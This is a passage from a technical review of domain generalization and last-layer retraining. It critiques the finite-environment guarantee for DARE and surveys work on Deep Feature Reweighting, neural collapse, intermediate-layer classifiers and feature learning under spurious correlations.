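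For this theorem, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that some latent directions are invariant, while distortions and means vary arbitrarily in the others. Let Π be the projection onto the invariant directions. The weights with the best worst-case performance are then Πβ*, and DARE must use the training means to identify which directions to drop. The means are Gaussian with covariance matrix M, whose rank k is the number of varying directions.

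If the number of training domains E is at least k, DARE finds Πβ* with probability one. This is because k random Gaussian vectors in a k-dimensional space are almost surely linearly independent, so together they cover every varying direction. Most invariant prediction methods need one more domain.

The more ambitious part of the theorem concerns E below k. Earlier analyses gave guarantees only beyond such a threshold, and the abstract advertises "the first finite-environment convergence guarantee". With probability at least 1 − δ, DARE's excess risk exceeds that of Πβ* by at most a constant times

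(‖M‖/ξ) · (√(r/E) + max{√(log(1/δ)/E), log(1/δ)/E}).

Here ‖M‖ is the largest eigenvalue of M, and ξ is the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. The effective rank r is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, and the theorem requires E ≥ r domains. If a few directions account for most of the variation, r is much smaller than k, so a few domains would seem to be enough.

The proof, however, bounds the extra risk by a multiple of ‖Π̂ − Π‖, the greatest length this matrix can give a vector of length one. When E is below k, the training means cannot cover all the varying directions, so Π̂ keeps at least one direction u that Π drops. Then (Π̂ − Π)u = u, and the norm is at least 1. The difference of two orthogonal projections never has a norm above 1, so the norm is exactly 1 for every E below k. It falls to 0 at E = k, which is the same abrupt threshold that the theorem was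 supposed to smooth out.

The bound itself leads to the same conclusion. If M has at least two zero eigenvalues, as it does whenever there are two or more invariant directions, then ξ = 0 and the bound is infinite. A more generous reading takes ξ to be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, λₖ. The sum of the eigenvalues is at least kλₖ, so r ≥ kλₖ/λ₁, where λ₁ = ‖M‖. The main term then satisfies

(λ₁/λₖ)√(r/E) ≥ √(λ₁/λₖ) · √(k/E) ≥ √(k/E),

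which exceeds 1 whenever E is below k. If M has full rank, the original definition of ξ does not help either. With d eigenvalues at least ξ apart, λ₁/ξ is at least d − 1, and the main term is again at least 1. The inequality may well be true, but it shows no convergence in the range for which it was stated.

DARE may still improve gradually below the threshold as the number of training domains grows. If the means spread evenly over the k varying directions, E training domains remove on average a fraction E/k of the squared weight that DARE should drop. With k = 100, five training domains would leave 95% of it, so the improvement would be small on benchmarks with three to five training domains.

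The abstract in the paper's workshop listing repeats the minimax and finite-environment claims, and the listing has no correction. In the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues thank Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla for finding an error in an earlier version of a lemma, but that lemma supports the logistic solution and does not affect either problem.

In a newer analysis, *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) draw training and test domains at random from the same population. They assume only that some classifier in the chosen class has an error below a target τ, by some margin, in every domain, and they make no assumptions about how domains distort the features. The learner must find a classifier that meets the target in nearly all new domains.

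The number of training domains required depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains for which, however one splits the set in two, some classifier has error below τ minus the margin on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. If many such splits are possible, success in the training domains is weak evidence of success in the next one. Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of domains required, and these bounds match up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound comes from choosing the classifier whose highest error on any training domain is smallest.

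In the worst case, this dimension grows in proportion to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an intercept on 2,048 features, the VC dimension is 2,049, so the general bound requires thousands of domains. But the dimension can be as low as 1 if the domains are similar enough. Three training domains may therefore be plenty or far too few, depending on how the domains relate to the classifiers being considered.

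### Unlabelled data from the test domain

For the version of DARE that uses unlabelled test images, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a bound that requires only one training domain. It assumes Gaussian latent variables, n_S labelled training examples and n_T unlabelled test examples. With probability at least 1 − 3/d, the excess risk is at most of order

(1 + ‖μ_T‖²) · (σ²d/n_S + d²(m_S/n_S + m_T/n_T)),

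where μ_T is the mean of the test features and σ² is the variance of the label noise. For each domain, m is the largest eigenvalue of its covariance divided by the cube of the smallest. This is the appendix version. The shortened bound in the main text has ‖μ_T‖² in place of 1 + ‖μ_T‖², which would wrongly make the error vanish for any test domain with mean zero.

Unlike the worst-case bound, this one goes to zero as the samples grow, but it holds only if both sample sizes are at least of order m·d². With 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million, while the largest domain in the four datasets has fewer than 200,000 images. If the eigenvalues range from 0.1 to 1, m is 1,000, which raises the requirement to the order of 4 billion.

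The experiments with unlabelled data were far outside the range of the theorem. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that DARE did not beat dedicated adaptation methods there because there were too few images, but a poor fit between the model and real features could also explain the result. Repeating the comparison with about 30 features would help separate the two explanations, because d² would then be 900, which is less than the number of images in any of these domains.

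## When is retraining the last layer enough?

Since 2022, several groups have frozen the features of ERM networks and fitted new last layers, often with large gains. Most of them did not study domain generalization, so their results bear only indirectly on the claim by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The main difference is in the data that fit the new layer:

| Method | Data that fit the last layer | How the test data differ from those data |
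|---|---|---|
| Cheating classifier | Labelled images from the training domains and the test domain | New images from a domain already seen |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Held-out labelled examples, with equal numbers from every group | New examples from groups already seen |
| DARE | Labelled images from the training domains | A new domain |

DFR addresses spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, water or land. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier can fail on this group and still have high average accuracy. Researchers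 therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

The Waterbirds training data contains all four groups, and only their proportions change in the test data, so DFR solves an easier problem than DARE.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ERM and discard its last layer. From the validation data they take every example of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group. They fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of these examples, repeat this with ten random samples, and average the weights. The balanced set is small compared with the number of features, so they add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.

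The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. GroupDRO trains the whole network and needs group labels for all training examples, while DFR needs them only for the validation set.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
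| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

DFR lowers average accuracy when the groups keep their training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested their networks on birds against plain grey to check whether ERM had learned the birds as well as the backgrounds. A network trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained on images where the background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. A network trained only on grey images reached 95.5% on grey test images, so the spurious backgrounds had hardly harmed the features for recognising birds.

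These networks started from ImageNet features, but the effect also appeared in small networks trained from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in 99% of images, retraining the last layer worked well for all three.

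Kirichenko and colleagues describe the work of Rosenfeld and colleagues as independent, concurrent and complementary to their own. Both papers find that ERM learns useful features, but they share no datasets or experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that last-layer retraining motivates DARE but is not part of it, and that neither method transfers easily to the other's problem. DARE's whitening step may still transfer, since *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening helps linear classifiers on frozen features.

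One of their ImageNet experiments comes closer to domain generalization. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on ordinary photographs and stylized copies without the original textures. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions, rose from 23.8% to 27.2%. A whole network trained on the same mixture reached 27.6%, so retraining the last layer achieved about nine tenths of the gain. On ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, the new last layer raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while the whole network reached 45.7%. So even with the same network and retraining data, whether the old features are good enough depends on the kind of shift.

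### What makes the features good?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare features from different training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. After DFR retrained both networks' last layers, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for GroupDRO. With retrained last layers, no special training method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. Retraining did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. This agrees with what Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded about IRM and GroupDRO in domain generalization.

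Pretraining mattered much more than the training method. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy after DFR was 94% on Waterbirds, compared with 56% for the same architecture trained from random weights. On satellite images the figures were 44% and 28%. On CelebA, which has far more training images than Waterbirds, they were 88% and 86%. So ERM does not reliably learn good enough features from a few thousand images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' result may depend on ImageNet pretraining.

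Waterbirds is also a weak test of what ERM learns from the task itself. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, and finetuning raised this only to 92.9%. For ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, finetuning raised the figure from 94% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. On their other image datasets, training on the task improved the features of every network they tried.

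Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. The relationship was nearly linear on Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images but weak on chest X-rays, where the original last layer often needed little correction.

### Does retraining help by itself?

In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data. This seemed to mean that fitting the layer on fresh examples makes it more robust, whatever those examples are. If so, retraining the last layer might also help in a new domain without data from that domain.

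Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first tried to explain the effect by neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class tend to converge on the class average late in training. Large groups dominate that average, so the original last layer would be biased towards them. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a layer fitted to them might approach the maximum-margin classifier. That classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, which makes it more robust under some conditions.

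Their measurements did not support this explanation. Under neural collapse, the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes should approach zero. It stayed well above zero on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained layers were also still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin predicted its accuracy poorly.

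They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the examples held out for retraining the other networks. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced.

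This also explains why some methods appeared to work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives more weight to held-out examples when the ERM network assigns a low probability to their correct label. These examples often come from small groups, so the weighting indirectly balances the groups. In LaBonte's earlier Waterbirds experiment, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, retraining partly made up for an unsuitable method of balancing the classes during ERM.

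In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) add that weighting examples does work when only the last layer is retrained, but that the best weights depend on how many features the layer has relative to the amount of data.

Hill and colleagues did not test new domains, but their finding suggests that in domain generalization, the cheating classifier gains mainly from having labels from the test domain. That would also explain why DARE's gains are much smaller.

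### How much can the last layer recover?

A new last layer can use only the features it receives. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) question whether those features hold enough information, and they list the work of Rosenfeld and colleagues among the studies that assume the features do. They froze published networks, fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output, and compared the best earlier layer with the features that normally feed the last layer.

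With many labelled out-of-distribution examples, features from earlier layers of ResNets did better than the usual features by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 points in worst-group accuracy on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious features. The results were similar after controlling for the number of features. But on Waterbirds, an earlier layer reached 94.0% and the usual features 93.9%. Vision transformers, a different type of image network, gained at most 1.3 points from using earlier layers on the three datasets tested.

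The differences were larger when the classifiers were fitted on the original training data alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh call this setting "zero-shot", but they used labelled out-of-distribution examples to choose the layer and the training settings, which domain generalization, strictly defined, also does not allow.

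They suggest that the features feeding the last layer are too specialized to the training distribution. To test this, they measured how far test examples lie from training examples of the same group, relative to the distances among those training examples. For small groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, this ratio changed more in the features feeding the last layer than in earlier layers.

Uselis and Oh did not test on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home or DomainNet. The most similar dataset they used is ImageNet-R, where using an earlier layer gained only 0.34 points on average with classifiers fitted on the training data. Their largest gain with ample labels was on Colored MNIST, where the labelling rule changes between domains. Their results therefore show that the usual features can lose useful information, but don't show that this happens on the datasets behind the 2022 claim. ERM also trained the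 earlier layers, so the network as a whole may have learned enough even where its final features are inadequate.

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that some of the loss is permanent because training tends to keep only the features it needs. Their example has two possible features, a and b, with positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No linear classifier gets all four points right, so the best one misclassifies the rarest. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "a is greater than ½" gets the other three right, so the network doesn't need b.

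Suppose that half the examples in a new task are negatives at (0, 1) and a quarter lie at each of the positive points. Feature b would separate the classes perfectly. A linear classifier that uses only a can't exceed 75% accuracy, however many new labels it is trained on, because the negative examples' value of a lies between those of the two positive points.

As evidence from trained networks, Yang and colleagues cite results on the two-part images of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which one half shows a digit that matches the label 99% of the time. A new last layer fitted on balanced data reached 94% accuracy when the other half showed clothing and 81% when it showed cars and trucks, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues described the retrained accuracy as almost optimal, which fits the 3-point gap for clothing better than the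 9-point gap for cars and trucks.

A medical example shows another limit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, almost half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. To balance the validation and test sets, they pasted patches into some of the malignant images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

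| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 95.8 |

Retraining used only 240 images, which supports the idea that a small labelled set can help a great deal. Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst under ERM. But after retraining, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. Malignant lesions also became much easier to classify if they had a patch, possibly because the new layer learned to recognise pasted patches, which appeared only in malignant images.

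Activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a feature responds to, suggested that some features respond to the lesion when it is alone but to the patch when one is present. A linear layer generally cannot undo this switch, and neither can a linear operation such as whitening. A linear layer could subtract the patch if the feature added lesion and patch together and another feature measured the patch alone. Activation maps are only rough evidence, though, and Le and colleagues caution against generalizing from this dataset.

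### Why ERM can learn both kinds of feature

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why ERM fails on new data yet often learns useful features. The paper analyses a small two-layer network whose inputs contain an invariant feature, a spurious feature and noise. The invariant feature agrees with the label equally often in every domain, while how often the spurious feature agrees with it varies.

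In one example from Chen and colleagues, the invariant feature matches the label 75% of the time, and the spurious one matches it 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. Both features help reduce the training error, so ERM learns both. Chen and colleagues prove that if the spurious feature correlates more strongly with the label on average, the network learns it faster at every step. The resulting classifier relies too much on the spurious feature, but a new last layer can still use the invariant one.

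How well retraining the last layer works depends on how far the network has learned the invariant feature. In a very simple network, IRM with a strong penalty provably learns neither the invariant nor the spurious feature when it starts from random weights. When it starts after enough ERM training, it strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. This may partly explain why IRM did better on frozen ERM features than when it trained a whole network. The proofs do not show how strongly a ResNet learns each feature.

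Chen and colleagues propose Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) for features that ERM learns poorly. FeAT divides the training examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. It then concentrates training on the wrong ones to add new features, and uses a penalty to preserve what the network has already learned. After several rounds, a method such as IRM trains the classifier on the richer features.

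This depends on the network making mistakes. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that FeAT reduces to ERM when the training loss is very low. Two of its four authors, Yongqiang Chen and Yatao Bian, also helped develop FeAT. The proof counts an example as correct if its loss is at most some threshold θ. If the average loss over N training examples is at most θ/N, the losses add up to at most θ, so no single loss can exceed θ. No example then counts as a mistake, and what remains of FeAT's objective is a multiple of the ERM loss.

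An average loss that low guarantees that the set of mistakes is empty, but it isn't necessary. The set is empty whenever the network gets every training example right, as large networks often do. Leng and colleagues instead train several networks at the same time and penalize them for learning similar features, which does not require any training errors.

Ananya Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that finetuning can distort good pretrained features and lower accuracy on out-of-distribution data. But in the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues, finetuned features usually gave the cheating classifier a larger advantage than pretrained features did. Both findings can be true because finetuning can add information about the task while losing some that would have helped in other domains. With a strong pretrained network, it may therefore be better to fit a last layer to the original features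 than to finetune the network first.
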